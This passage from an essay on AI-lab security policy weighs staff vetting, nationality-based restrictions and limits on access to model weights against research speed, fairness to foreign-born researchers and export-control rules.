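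*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information to itself and give labs only a recommendation. That would protect sources, but an innocent applicant who never sees that information can't correct an error in it, so any such arrangement should include an independent appeal.

### Costs and objections

Security can slow research. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. OpenAI accepts that its new safety requirements slow its model releases. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August while it strengthened its research systems, although the aim was mainly to contain its models.

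In 2024, Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI replied to the argument about speed, calling it an illusion that going slower on security keeps America ahead of China, because China was routinely stealing what the labs developed. He gave no public evidence of routine theft, but his reply can hold without it. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its foreign rivals, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. With the 40% risk in the example, its expected lead is 3.6 months. If shared controls cut the risk to 10%, they increase the expected lead as long as they delay the lab by less than two months.

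That calculation doesn't fully answer DePue's point about competition between companies. A lab that slows down alone may lose customers to an American rival, while much of the benefit of preventing a theft goes to everyone else. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments could set the same minimum requirements for all labs, or share the cost. I find this the most convincing reply because it deals with the incentive DePue describes.

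Staff may also resent the checks. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly because it attracts people and helps them develop ideas. Vetting could make colleagues suspicious of one another. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, five of them disloyal, and a check that catches half of the disloyal ones but wrongly flags 10% of the others. Checking everyone would catch two or three disloyal employees and wrongly flag about 500 loyal ones. If the lab checked only the 50 people who can read the weights, it would wrongly flag about five. Limits on access are easier to accept, because they apply to everyone and don't imply that anyone is disloyal. They also make staff safer, since a recruiter has less reason to threaten someone who can't copy the weights.

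The sharpest dispute is about nationality. Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, argues that weak federal oversight of AI companies and their foreign employees threatens national security. According to Mint's *AI national security threat*, she also argues that a spy can learn a lot without stealing a model. A foreign government may also have more power over someone whose family lives in that country.

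But a nationality rule would miss some people and exclude many who pose no threat. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the former OpenAI engineer who denies spying for Saudi Arabia, is a lawful permanent resident of the United States, so American export rules don't treat him as a foreign person.

Just Security recommends looking at contacts and conduct instead. American arms-export rules already take this approach in some cases, with screening for regular travel to certain countries, business ties there, and continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals. This is fairer than a ban, but the burden would still be unequal. A Chinese researcher who visits her parents every year would face more questions than a colleague from Ohio, even if neither had done anything wrong. A lab can reduce the harm by asking such questions only for the most sensitive jobs and letting people challenge the result.

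Labs would also lose a large share of their best researchers under broad limits. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, found that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Another study found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Both figures suggest that these people would be very hard to replace, though neither measures the staff of frontier labs. Some would probably take their knowledge to China, which recruits actively.

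Anthropic faced a version of this problem in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of the company's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after about two weeks of negotiation.

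Supporters of limits can reply that a lab can keep foreign researchers away from the weights without dismissing them. Most could work through a restricted interface, as their American colleagues would. Export law may still force some exclusions, because the government's policy is to deny Chinese nationals licences for military technical data. Just Security proposes excluding them from tests designed to produce weapons-related answers, but not from the models altogether.
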